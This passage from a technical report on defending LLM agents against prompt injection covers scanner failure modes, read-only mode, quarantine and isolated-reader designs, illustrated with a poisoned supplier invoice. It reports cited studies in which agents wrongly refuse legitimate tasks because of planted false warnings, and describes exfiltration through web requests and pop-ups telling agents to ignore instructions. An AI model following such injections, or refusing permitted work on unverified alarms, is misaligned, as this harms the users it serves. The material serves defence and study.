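Suspicion alone seldom justifies a block, which in the payments agent's example was the cheapest verdict only above a 78% chance of poisoning.

### Attacks that cause wrong refusals

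Stricter guards can refuse a lot of useful work without stopping more attacks. In tests by Kachuee and colleagues, AgentDoG, a model that reviews an agent's whole run, cut GPT-5.6 Terra's score on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%, and 13.0% of attacks still succeeded. With MAS-Guard, the score was 48.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded, though these are results from MAS-Guard's own developers.

Attackers can also cause wrong refusals deliberately. Someone may be able to delay a supplier's payment without taking over an agent, just by getting a sentence that looks like an injection into the supplier's invoice, perhaps through a product description the supplier copies from elsewhere. MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict from any of its checks, so one false alarm is enough to block a message, whereas GitHub Next's harm gate normally needs two matching votes.

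An agent may also refuse work on its own. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) put false warnings into documents and records that agents had to read. Each warning described an urgent compliance hold but was openly attributed to an unverified outside source. The company's own records showed no hold, so the right response was to check them and finish the task. Xiao ran 51 tasks, once with the warning and once without it, then repeated the test with the agent prompted to put caution first.

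| Model | Tasks lost to the false warning, standard prompt | Tasks lost to the false warning, cautious prompt | Tasks completed without a warning, standard and cautious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% and 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% and 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% and 96% |

A task counts as lost if the agent completed it without the warning but failed it with the warning. The result is clearest for Gemini 3 Flash because the cautious prompt didn't affect its work on clean documents. A company that tested it only on clean documents would therefore miss the problem. GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks under the cautious prompt even without a warning, so some of its losses may have other causes. Each figure comes from a single run per task.

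Xiao also tested the opposite error, in which agents ignore a real restriction. In seven tasks, the agent had to leave a document alone because of a lawsuit. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven when the document contained an explicit prohibition, but in none when it gave only the facts, such as the case number and the document's place on a legal hold list. GPT-5.4 held back in 95% of runs with the prohibition and 48% with only the facts. Gemini 3 Flash held back in three tasks with the prohibition and one with only the facts.

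There were only seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference is statistically significant. In a second set of seven tasks, about publishing documents, the difference disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. The prohibition was also more explicit about what the agent must not do, so the alarming vocabulary may not have caused the difference. This is weak evidence that models respond more to a warning's style than to its content, but it is enough to justify testing for that effect.

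Xiao's remedy is to label the source of each warning and tell the agent to check the warning against official records or the content itself. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, the three models completed 13% to 33% under the cautious prompt and 73% to 100% with the remedy. On the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Even with the remedy, each model leaked some confidential data in one to three of seven publishing tasks.

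Xiao supplied the correct source labels in this experiment, but a real system would have to establish them itself. When Xiao forged the labels on the document tasks, the results barely changed, because agents could still consult the official records. When Xiao altered the records as well, the agents stopped at least 93% of the time, which was the right response given the altered records.

If a PDF in the invoice chain mentions a legal hold, the agent should check the company's own list of holds. NetInjectBench treats permissions the same way, using an approval record because a claim in a ticket can't authorise a change. Xiao's remedy makes an exception for real confidential data, telling an agent that finds it to stop, whoever pointed the data out.

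Xiao tested agents rather than safety layers, but a judge model told to err on the side of caution may raise an alarm just as easily.

### When the scanner fails

Sometimes an inspection produces no verdict because the scanner crashes, times out or can't parse the file. The operator has to decide in advance whether to allow such files (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

Unlike GitHub Next's harm gate, which fails closed, MAS-Guard fails open. If its optional deadline expires, MAS-Guard cancels the remaining checks, records the timeout and lets the message through. Its judge models also have instructions to allow doubtful cases.

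Failing open keeps the agents working, but it lets an attacker get a file through by making it slow to inspect. A long PDF may be enough, since *PhantomLint* took over a minute to check an average conference paper. Failing closed prevents this, but a broken scanner then stops every document in the company. An attacker could also cause that with one file that crashes the scanner.

Anthropic ran into a related problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine and left inside only the code that the agent executes. The agent can now answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails, and Anthropic says the change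 reduced security only slightly.

A safety layer could likewise restrict only the dangerous part of the work. While the scanner is down, the payments agent should receive no new documents, but it can keep working with those the layer has already cleared. An agent that only summarises text for one employee could accept unscanned files with a warning, as long as no other agent acts on its summaries.

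The layer should also distinguish a bad file from a scanner outage. If one file fails while others pass, the failure is a reason to suspect that file, and refusing it affects only its sender. If every file fails, the scanner is probably at fault, and the layer can keep the files until the scanner works again.

### Verdicts that come too late

A correct verdict doesn't help if it comes after the agent has done the damage. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in 2026 researchers got the AI agent Manus to run code hidden in an email before it warned the owner, and that the flaw has since been fixed.

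If an injection has already made the agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore favours inspecting tool results before they enter the model's context. This adds delay, but a small, fast model can do the inspection and keep the delay short.

Damage can occur before the model reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings file at startup and ran a command an attacker had put in it, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings. A safety layer should likewise finish inspecting a file before any other program opens it.

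If the delay is a problem, the model could start reading while the inspection runs, as long as the software holds back every tool call and message until the verdict arrives. If the verdict is block, the software has to remove the file from the context, discard everything the model wrote after opening it, and restart the model from just before that point, because the model's later notes and plans may repeat what it read.

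## Read-only mode: what it prevents and what it leaves open

Read-only mode switches off the tools an agent could use to change, send or run anything. The document may still take over the model, but the company accepts that risk because the mode limits what the model can then do. Read-only mode is useful when a document is too doubtful to allow but someone needs to work on it now.

### How an untrusted read removes tools

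*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes the whole mechanism under the name capability attenuation. It has four steps:

1. The agent reads text from an untrusted source, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message, and the software that runs the agent marks the agent as contaminated.
2. The software refuses high-risk actions, or holds them until someone approves them.
3. The agent goes on summarising, classifying and extracting. It may also write ordinary output files, which the software marks as derived from untrusted text.
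4. The software restores the tools after a context reset, which gives the model an empty context, or after an outside procedure has cleared the material.

An action is high-risk if it can store, spread or carry out instructions in the untrusted text. This includes saving a note that the agent will load in a later session, and editing a workflow that another agent follows.

The outside procedure in the last step can be a person's approval, a signature check, or a program that checks the data against fixed rules. The model's own classification of the text as harmless doesn't count.

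Some reads need not trigger the switch. The paper separates exposed reads, in which the file's text reaches the model, from opaque reads, in which an ordinary program opens the file and returns only a short result in a fixed format, such as "valid" or an error code. For the invoice, a program could compare the account number with the supplier list and return "match" or "no match". The payments agent would get the answer it needs and could keep its tools, because none of the supplier's text would have reached it.

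The paper tested attenuation only together with its other defences. On one agent framework, the combination blocked every attack tried, and ordinary work continued. The paper withholds detailed measurements until the makers of the affected frameworks have dealt with the flaws, so we don't know how much work is lost. Its guarantee requires the software to check every exposed read and every high-risk action, so a single tool that bypasses the check breaks the guarantee.

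### Why the model must not control the switch

The switch for read-only mode is in a separate program because an injection could take over the model. If the model could turn off read-only mode, the injection could make it do so. A poisoned document can still change which actions the model attempts, but the software blocks any that read-only mode doesn't allow.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar applies the same reasoning to any change in an agent's tools, credentials or network rules. The agent may propose a change, but a person has to approve it in a way the agent can't imitate, such as a passkey that requires a fingerprint. McKerchar also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so the software should ask only about rare and irreversible actions.

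Read-only mode can also fail because a developer connected its switch to the wrong setting. Agent software often has one setting for which tools are available and another for which tools run without asking the user. *Monotone-Narrowing Multi-Layer Tool-Capability Downgrade at the Agent-SDK Boundary* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a defect in which the restriction applies only to the approval setting, so tools that can make changes remain available. In the paper's design, the set of tools can only shrink as a request passes through the system, and the request fails if the set ends up empty or contains a forbidden tool. The design also includes tests of the settings the agent software receives, because settings a developer wrote elsewhere may never reach it.

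### Prismata: read-only for part of a web page

A shopping page mixes the shop's own buttons with reviews and advertisements written by strangers. Making the whole page read-only stops the agent from ordering anything, but without any restriction a poisoned review can lead the agent to any button on the page. The agent's tool call is little help in identifying risky clicks, because "click element 101" might buy a product, post a message or reset a password, depending on the site.

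*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) presents a system that sets permissions for each element of a page. Elements are nested, so a button might be inside a product box, which is inside the main part of the page. For each button, link or form field, a language model decides whether the user's task requires that control. The model receives only the task and the chain of elements that leads down to the control. A poisoned review elsewhere on the page is not in the chain, so it can't influence the decision.

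The chain sometimes includes a stranger's text, so a second check works down from the top and labels each level by who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It fixes the label for one level before it looks at the next. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything beneath as user content without reading it. It never gives anything inside an element more trust than the element itself. This rule is adapted from the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for protecting data from less trusted sources.

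A separate model, which receives the task but not the page, decides which kinds of content the task requires. Ordinary code then deletes the rest from the agent's view. It also removes the identifiers the agent would need to click on anything read-only, and rejects any click that an element's permissions don't allow. If the two checks on a control disagree, the stricter one applies. An agent told to order the best-reviewed bow tie can therefore read the reviews but not reply to them.

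Villa and Tan tested Prismata with an agent running GPT-5.4 mini on WebArena, a collection of realistic test websites. The attacks were pop-ups that imitated advertisements, and an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
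|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Claims the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about 11% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The agent failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the loss for a more capable agent could be quite different.

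These results are only partly about read-only mode, because Prismata can delete a pop-up completely when the task doesn't require advertisements, and Villa and Tan count deletion and read-only together as a successful defence. They also tested an injection that tries to make the agent change the email address on the user's account, which is closer to what read-only mode is for. The attack succeeded in 1 of 42 attempts without Prismata and none with it, which is too few to show a difference. On 20 tasks with attacks adapted to the defence, the attacks' success rates fell from between 65% and 100% to zero. With so few tasks, the true rate for any one attack could still be up to about 15%.

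The second check works only if a heading or similar clue comes before the untrusted content. Villa and Tan used language models to label 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 web pages. Only 1,086 pieces contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no clue above them. Villa and Tan report this as 0.1% of all untrusted content, but it is 8.7% of the content the agent could click or fill in, which is what an attacker would look for. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should be harmless on a well-built site, and 15 were buttons, form fields and other controls.

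Prismata also needs extra model calls, which raised the cost of running 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62 with earlier labels stored for reuse. Its labelling can be too strict. On 20 pages that an expert labelled by hand, the most cautious model, GPT-5.4 nano, restricted about 17% of the elements the expert would have left available. Of the elements it left available, the expert would have restricted about 1.3%.

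### Read-only for a site, a turn or a session

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits its browser agent site by site, using two sets of origins. An origin is roughly the web address that content comes from. The agent may read content from a read-only origin, but may click and type only on a read-writable one. A gating function that never receives web content decides which origins the task requires, and the agent can't add one without the function's approval.

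Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described a limit to sites relevant to the task and human approval for financial transactions, but no separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome has one yet. Classifying whole sites as read-only or read-writable also treats a shop's reviews the same as its checkout button, because both usually come from the same address.

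*Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026) applies the restriction for one turn, meaning one user message and the agent's response to it. If the message includes a new untrusted attachment, the software refuses calls to the four tools that write files, edit files, generate files and run commands. This applies to all users, including administrators. The tools become available again on the next turn without an attachment. A web page that the agent fetches by itself is not an attachment, so restricting the tools after a fetch would need a separate trigger.

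Restrictions can also cover a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Read-only mode removes the third. If a task requires all three, Meta calls for a new session with an empty context, or for supervision such as human approval.

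The rule also permits some one-way switches during a session. An agent could browse the internet without access to internal systems, then gain that access once the software has cut off its outside communication. Data can't leave because the agent never has private data and an outside connection at the same time.

The invoice chain shows how several agents together can break this rule even when each appears to satisfy it. The intake agent reads untrusted mail, while the payments agent can send money but reads only internal records. Those records contain text from outside, so the chain as a whole has all three properties. To apply the rule, the company has to treat a record derived from an untrusted PDF as untrusted input.

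Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, restricts outside connections whether or not a document looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. It disables or limits features that an attacker could use to get data out, including live browsing and agent mode. It is not fully read-only, because an administrator may leave selected write actions on. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, users can switch it off for a single chat, while administrators control it for managed workspaces.

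| Design | Scope | Trigger | What restores the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villa and Tan | Part of a page | Untrusted content that the task requires | Nothing within a page state; the system checks permissions again after each action |
| Parker | A site | The gating function permits reading only | The gating function's approval |
| Assuncao | One turn | A new attachment | The next turn without an attachment |
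| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | The agent's whole context | Untrusted text reaches the model | A context reset or outside clearance |
| Meta | A session | Untrusted input together with private data | A new session, or supervision |
| OpenAI | An account or a workspace role | A user or administrator turns it on | A user or administrator turns it off |

A narrower restriction leaves the agent more useful but requires more correct decisions. Prismata has to label every control on a page correctly, whereas a session-wide restriction only requires knowing that something untrusted came in. The session-wide restriction is better for the payments agent, which handles few documents and can lose a lot of money on one.

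### When the tools come back

Suppose an employee attaches the supplier's invoice and asks for a summary. Under the turn-based design, the agent reads the hidden line while its four tools are off. The employee then asks the agent to update the payment schedule. Because this message has no attachment, the agent can edit files again, but the invoice is still in its context. The agent can now follow an instruction written to take effect in a later turn. Even without such an instruction, it may copy the false account number into the schedule as part of the update.

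Assuncao's disclosure includes a safeguard for attachment text that stays in the conversation. The software wraps the text in a label that marks it as data, not instructions, and reapplies the label every time it reloads the conversation's history, including after it has shortened an old conversation to save space. If the software didn't reapply the label, the text could look like something the user wrote.

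But the model can ignore this label, just as it can ignore delimiters. The agent's summary of the invoice also needs a label, because the summary can repeat the false number in the agent's words.

The disclosure's log links every tool call, including refused ones, to the attachment that may have caused it. Investigators can use the log to find the file after an incident, and the safety layer could also use it before any damage occurs. If an agent in read-only mode tries to run a command the user never asked for, the attachment is a likely cause. The layer should then keep the tools off and quarantine the file instead of restoring full access on the next turn.

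A context reset is safer because it removes the poisoned text. It also removes the agent's work, so the company will want to carry some of it over, but a saved summary can bring the injection back. A few fields checked by an ordinary program are safer to carry over than prose. For the invoice, these could be the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's identity, while the account number comes from the supplier list.

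Restoring tools in response to a trusted request is also risky because the person making the request has not vouched for everything else in the agent's context. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) studies monitors that withdraw tools when an agent reads untrusted content and return them when it receives trusted input or starts a new session. In one of its examples, the user plans one payment, but the agent makes two, first to the attacker and then for the bill. If the software restores the payment tool for a request to pay a bill, it should permit only one payment, to a payee on an approved list.

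### Data can leave through a web request

A read-only agent can still leak data if it is allowed to fetch web pages. To fetch a page, the agent sends a request to the site, and the model can put information into the address it requests. Whoever runs the site receives that information. The EchoLeak attack used such a request to get data out of Copilot.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured such leaks with an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. A user asked the agent to summarize a web page while its context contained secret data. In 423 of 480 runs with a poisoned page (88.1%), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary contained no sign of the leak, so a filter on the agent's final answer would have missed those attacks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

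Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 66.7% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

The test favoured the attacker because the model was small, its standing instructions contained no security advice, and the secrets were already in its context. The 88% is therefore not an estimate for commercial agents. The result for the list of permitted domains is more likely to carry over to them, because the program that enforces the list doesn't depend on the model. The list can still fail if the attacker gains control of a permitted site or finds one that forwards requests elsewhere. A strict list also prevents an agent from doing open-ended research.

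There are several less restrictive ways to control web requests. In Chrome, a fixed check allows an address written by the model only if it is already known and public. Meta suggests that a travel assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also blocks retrieving images from the web, which removes another automatic request. With these limits, search results may be old or missing.

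Access to private data needs its own limit, even when every outside connection is closed. An injection can make the agent collect confidential records and put them in a summary, which someone may later forward. OpenAI rates read actions in trusted apps as a medium risk because they can supply data that then leaks by another route. To check an invoice, the payments agent needs the purchase order and the supplier's record, but not the payroll.

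### The invoice in read-only mode

With its payment tool off, the payments agent can't transfer money, even if the hidden line misleads it. But it may still write a short summary that gives the amount, the due date and the new account number without reporting that the number has changed. That summary would be wrong even though it matches the PDF's text.

A document can influence an agent's conclusions without giving it any instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. Under the paper's standard, an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of a document relevant to the task. That is hard to enforce by switching off tools, because the damage happens while the agent does what read-only mode permits. For example, a supplier's brochure could lead an agent to recommend that supplier, and every tool call in the log would look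 normal.

Restricting an agent's actions does not stop a poisoned document from misleading it, as the designers of these defenses acknowledge. Prismata does not cover fake reviews that sway a purchase, because reading reviews is part of the task. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the problems the Rule of Two does not solve. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

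The wrong account number becomes dangerous when the summary reaches someone who can pay. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even when a defence guards an action, text can influence people, other programs and later agents outside that action. Its rule is to treat the text as untrusted again when it returns to a component that can act. In the invoice chain, an agent that receives the summary should lose its payment tool just as if it had opened the PDF. The software can enforce this only if the summary carries a taint label, which marks it as coming from an untrusted source.

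A person can make the same mistake as an agent. The earlier cost example put the average loss from a poisoned invoice in read-only mode at 60, which assumes that people rarely act on a false summary. Suppose instead that a clerk copies the false number and loses 10,000 in one case out of 20. The average loss rises to 500. With the other costs unchanged, read-only is cheaper than allow when

500p + 5(1 − p) < 1,000p

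which holds when p, the chance that the invoice is poisoned, is above about 1%. It is cheaper than quarantine only when p is below about 1.4%. Before, read-only was the cheapest verdict from 0.5% to 12%. If people pay straight from the agent's summaries, the company gains almost nothing from having a read-only verdict.

The company can avoid most of this loss by changing what the agent writes. The agent fills in a form that has fields for the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, but not for an account number. An ordinary program takes the account number from the supplier list and warns the clerk if the one on the invoice differs, so that the clerk can check with the supplier. A false amount could still get through, so the same program should compare the amount with the purchase order.

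### Tools that must be off

An agent is in read-only mode only if it can't send data or change anything except its own labelled report. Assuncao's turn-based design lists four tools, which cover files and commands, but an agent with an email or payment tool needs a longer list.

| Switch off | What an injection could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Payments, purchases and form submissions | Spend money or accept terms |
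| Changes to files, databases and settings, including the supplier list | Plant a false record that another agent will trust |
| Commands, scripts and code with access to files or the network | Replace most of the other tools on this list |
| Email, chat, public posts and direct messages to other agents | Send data out or pass on the injection |
| Live web requests to addresses the model writes, and automatic loading of images and link previews | Send data out in the address |
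| Long-term memory and shared notes | Return in a later session |
| Scheduled tasks and new sub-agents | Act later, or through an agent that still has its tools |
| New tools, changed permissions and self-approval | Turn read-only mode off |

The agent can keep tools that search the document, do arithmetic, read stored copies of web pages, and look up the internal records the task requires. It also needs one way to return its report. The software should label that report as derived from an untrusted source before anyone else receives it.

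A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it is safe. A tool called "search" may send the query to an outside company, and one called "preview" may load every image in a file. It is safer to start with no tools and add only those that someone has checked. Assuncao's design for restricted channels works this way, starting from a fixed set of read-only tools that an operator's settings can reduce but not extend. With this method, a tool that a developer adds later stays off in read-only mode until someone has checked what it sends and changes.

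## Quarantine: holding, isolated reading, cleaning and release

"Quarantine" has two meanings in work on prompt injection. As a verdict, it means that the safety layer holds an artifact back from every working agent until a check ends. Researchers also call a separate model without tools a "quarantined LLM", although that model reads the suspect text immediately. "Isolated reader" is a clearer name for it. A company can combine holding with isolated reading. For example, an isolated reader can answer questions about an invoice while the PDF stays on hold.

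### The life of a held file

When the layer quarantines the supplier's PDF, it moves the original into a store that working agents can't open and files it under its hash. If the same PDF arrives again from another address, the layer finds the open case instead of starting a second one. Search indexes and preview tools must not have access to the store either. In EchoLeak, Copilot's own search brought the poisoned email to the model.

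The next agent receives a placeholder instead of the file. Like the error message after a block, it gives a standard reason and a permitted next step, but it also includes a case number and a deadline. The payments agent can then pay its other invoices and list this one as pending. The placeholder should not repeat the sender's file name, because that could also contain an injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes file names among the things an attacker may control. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), which quarantines suspect agents rather than files, has a similar rule for its alerts, which give a short reason code and never include the offending content.

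The hold gives the layer time for checks that are too slow to run on every file. The layer can run a second extraction program, compare every block of text with the rendered page, or have judge models vote under another policy. A detector like the one in *PhantomLint*, which takes about a minute per document, is practical here. The hold also leaves time for new evidence to arrive, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call or a report from another company that received the same file.

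After the check, the layer releases the original, releases a cleaned copy, or rejects the file. A release should also state which powers the receiving agent keeps, since a file can be safe enough for an agent in read-only mode but not for one that can make payments. The approval should apply only to the exact bytes that someone checked. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that works this way for build scripts. The system stores a person's approval as a hash of what they read, so any later edit makes the approval invalid. A cleaned PDF has a different hash from the original, so it needs its own approval.

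Every hold needs a deadline and a default outcome. Releasing files when time runs out has the same weakness as failing open, because an attacker can keep reviewers busy with hundreds of suspicious-looking files until the deadline passes. Rejection is the safer default for the payments agent, provided the company notifies the supplier at an address already on file. The deadline should fall well before the payment is due, and a person should get a warning before the deadline passes. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a product whose agents approve or deny employees' access requests. When an agent can't finish a task, a timer passes it to a person.

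### What email quarantine teaches

In Microsoft's email quarantine, employees can by default release ordinary spam to themselves, but only an administrator can release a message that contained malware. The right to release a file to an agent should likewise depend on the damage the file could do. The agent waiting for the file should never have that right, just as it must not control the switch for read-only mode.

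Microsoft also offers a setting called Dynamic Delivery, which shortens the wait. The filter delivers the text of a message immediately, with a placeholder for each attachment. It opens the attachments in an isolated environment and adds them to the message if they pass.

This practice could fail if it were copied directly for agents, because it assumes that the attachment is the dangerous part. The EchoLeak attack was in the text of the email. In a similar attack, a filter that delivered the text first would give the agent the injection and hold back a harmless attachment. An agent can safely be given early access to information that the sender did not write, such as the supplier's entry in the company's records, and to a few answers of a fixed type from an isolated reader.

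### A reader without tools

Willison proposed the isolated reader in April 2023 as half of his dual-LLM pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included the pattern in their 2025 catalogue of six designs. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. When the task requires something from such a text, the privileged model calls the isolated reader. The reader has no tools, so it can't act even if a poisoned document takes it over.

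One way to return the reader's answer is to restrict it to a form that can't contain an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices in a folder and emails them to the accounts department. A separate reader opens each file and returns only true or false for whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a realistic fake invoice.

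The other way is to let the privileged model use the answer without seeing it. For example, the reader finds an email address and saves it in a variable. The privileged model calls the email tool with that variable as the recipient, and an ordinary program fills in the address just before the email is sent. This protects the privileged model but doesn't necessarily prevent theft. If the variable held the account number from the poisoned invoice, the model would order a payment to the attacker without having read the PDF.

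A stricter system refuses to use untrusted values as inputs to important tools. *SPA* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks. The refusals stopped all four attacks that had succeeded without them, but cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because legitimate plans also depended on values from tool results. For a payment, it makes more sense to refuse untrusted values only for the recipient.

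The isolated reader should receive the suspect file but nothing confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a planner reads a user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the isolated reader to draft a reply from both, and sends it to the stranger. An injection in the email could make the reader copy the notes into the reply, and the planner would then send them to the stranger while following its plan exactly. The paper's tagged version of this pattern labels each value with its source, and a monitor checks the labels before the agent acts.

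Some systems use the reader only for suspicious material. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), for example, passes trusted web content straight to the privileged agent and sends the rest to an isolated one. This saves model calls, but an injection wrongly labelled as trusted reaches the privileged agent directly. The payments agent handles few enough documents that every supplier's invoice could go through the reader, whatever its detector score.

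### How much the reader may return

The reader's output can range from free text to nothing at all. In the version that *ORBIT* (2026) tests, the reader returns a written summary and has standing instructions to copy numbers and short identifiers exactly. A summary of the poisoned invoice would therefore probably contain the attacker's account number, and a hijacked reader could add an instruction of its own. At the other extreme, *Twin Agent* (2026) includes a comparison design in which the reader can't report back. In one test with GPT-5.2, no attack on this design succeeded, but the system didn't complete any tasks.

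Two designs from 2026 fall between these extremes. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) describes a design that lets the agent ask any question but requires it to choose the type of answer in advance. L3M's reader answers a question with one of three fixed words.

| Design | What the reader returns | What a hijacked reader could pass on |
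|---|---|---|
| *ORBIT* | A written summary | Instructions and false statements |
| Nikolić and colleagues | True or false, a number, a date, or one of up to ten listed options | A false value of the right type |
| Eisenach and colleagues | "Yes", "no" or "unclear" | The wrong word |
| Comparison design in *Twin Agent* | Nothing | Nothing |

In L3M's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A small program fetches the report and starts a new reader that has no access to the project or the network. The program asks the reader one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a certain component, and accepts only three possible one-word answers. If the reader times out, fails or returns anything else, the program records "unclear". It then discards the reader and passes the word to the agent.

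Eisenach and colleagues measure the limit in bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. Even when a page completely controls the reader, the reader can return only one of three words, so the page's influence is at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits per call. This assumes that the agent doesn't open the page itself and learns nothing from how long the reader takes or how it fails.

The information in the answers adds up over several calls. If each answer is one of three words, seventeen answers have 3^17, or about 129 million, possible combinations, which is more than the number of eight-digit account numbers. This doesn't endanger an agent that asks a few fixed questions, but an agent that keeps asking until it has pieced together a text defeats the protection. Nikolić and colleagues therefore allow at most five questions about any element of a page and tell the agent not to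 extract text letter by letter.

The type of answer matters even more than the number of calls. Untrusted Content Masking allows an answer to be a whole number between 0 and 99,999,999, which can carry an eight-digit account number in a single call. The agent has to set a minimum and maximum for every number, so a company can keep the range as narrow as the task permits.

### Results for Untrusted Content Masking

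On a web page, the system replaces everything the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent can still see the layout, the menus and the official text. To ask about a hidden element, the agent specifies the element, the question and the type of answer it needs. The reader writes a short explanation and then an answer. The software discards the explanation and passes on the answer only if it has the right type.

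Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required information that the masking hid. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with masking. About 15% of tasks cost less, apparently because the agents had less clutter to deal with.

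They also tried 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a real platform for software projects. The agents solved most of them, but four kinds required free text, such as a contributor's name or the contents of a file. As a fallback for these, the system lets the reader return text if the user approves it. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can edit the answer. With the fallback, the agents did as well as without any defence.

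None of these pages contained attacks. A separate security test used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 on GitLab, with injections written for 12 goals, such as deleting a project.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Warning in the prompt | 8% |
| Masking, with one poisoned element wrongly left visible | 6% |
| Masking | 0% |

Twelve goals are too few to establish a rate close to zero, and the uncertainty ranges for the first three rows overlap. The design is a better reason to trust the last row, because an instruction can't pass through a true-or-false answer. This holds only if the system masks every untrusted element. The main tests relied on labels that the site owner or the researchers had added by hand. When a language model used the page's structure to choose what to mask, it missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com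 and about 10% on GitLab.

A typed answer can still be false. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to invite a colleague to a project. The agent can't read the project names, so it goes down the list and has the reader check whether each one is the right project. An attacker's project makes the reader return "true", and the agent invites the colleague to the attacker's project. Checking every project before acting, and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering, would help.

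### The invoice through an isolated reader

While the supplier's PDF is on hold, the layer can give it to an isolated reader and build a record for the payments agent. The reader answers questions fixed in advance, and an ordinary program checks each answer.

| Field | Source | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Reader, as a number with a maximum | Must equal the amount on the purchase order |
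| Due date | Reader, as a date | Must fit the terms agreed with the supplier |
| Supplier number | Reader, as a number | Must belong to the supplier on the purchase order |
| Change of bank details mentioned | Reader: "yes", "no" or "unclear" | Anything but "no" goes to a clerk |
| Bank account | Company's own supplier list | The reader never supplies it |

As with the form suggested for read-only mode, no field accepts an account number. The company can therefore pay the invoice on time, to the old account, before anyone decides what to do with the PDF.

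The attacker can still try to falsify the other fields. If the order was for 8,900 and the reader returns 9,800, the answer has the right type but doesn't match the purchase order. A wrong supplier number is more dangerous if the attacker is also a registered supplier, because the company would then find the attacker's bank account in its own records. Checking the supplier number against the purchase order exposes this too. Bills without a purchase order, such as electricity bills, need to be compared with something else, perhaps the previous months' bills.

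A hijacked reader could also answer "no" when the PDF does announce a new bank account. The company would then pay the old account, which is the right outcome if the announcement is false. If it is true, the bank may return the payment or the supplier will complain. The company can then correct the mistake, so the reader's most likely errors in a design like this cause delay rather than theft.

### Rebuilding the file

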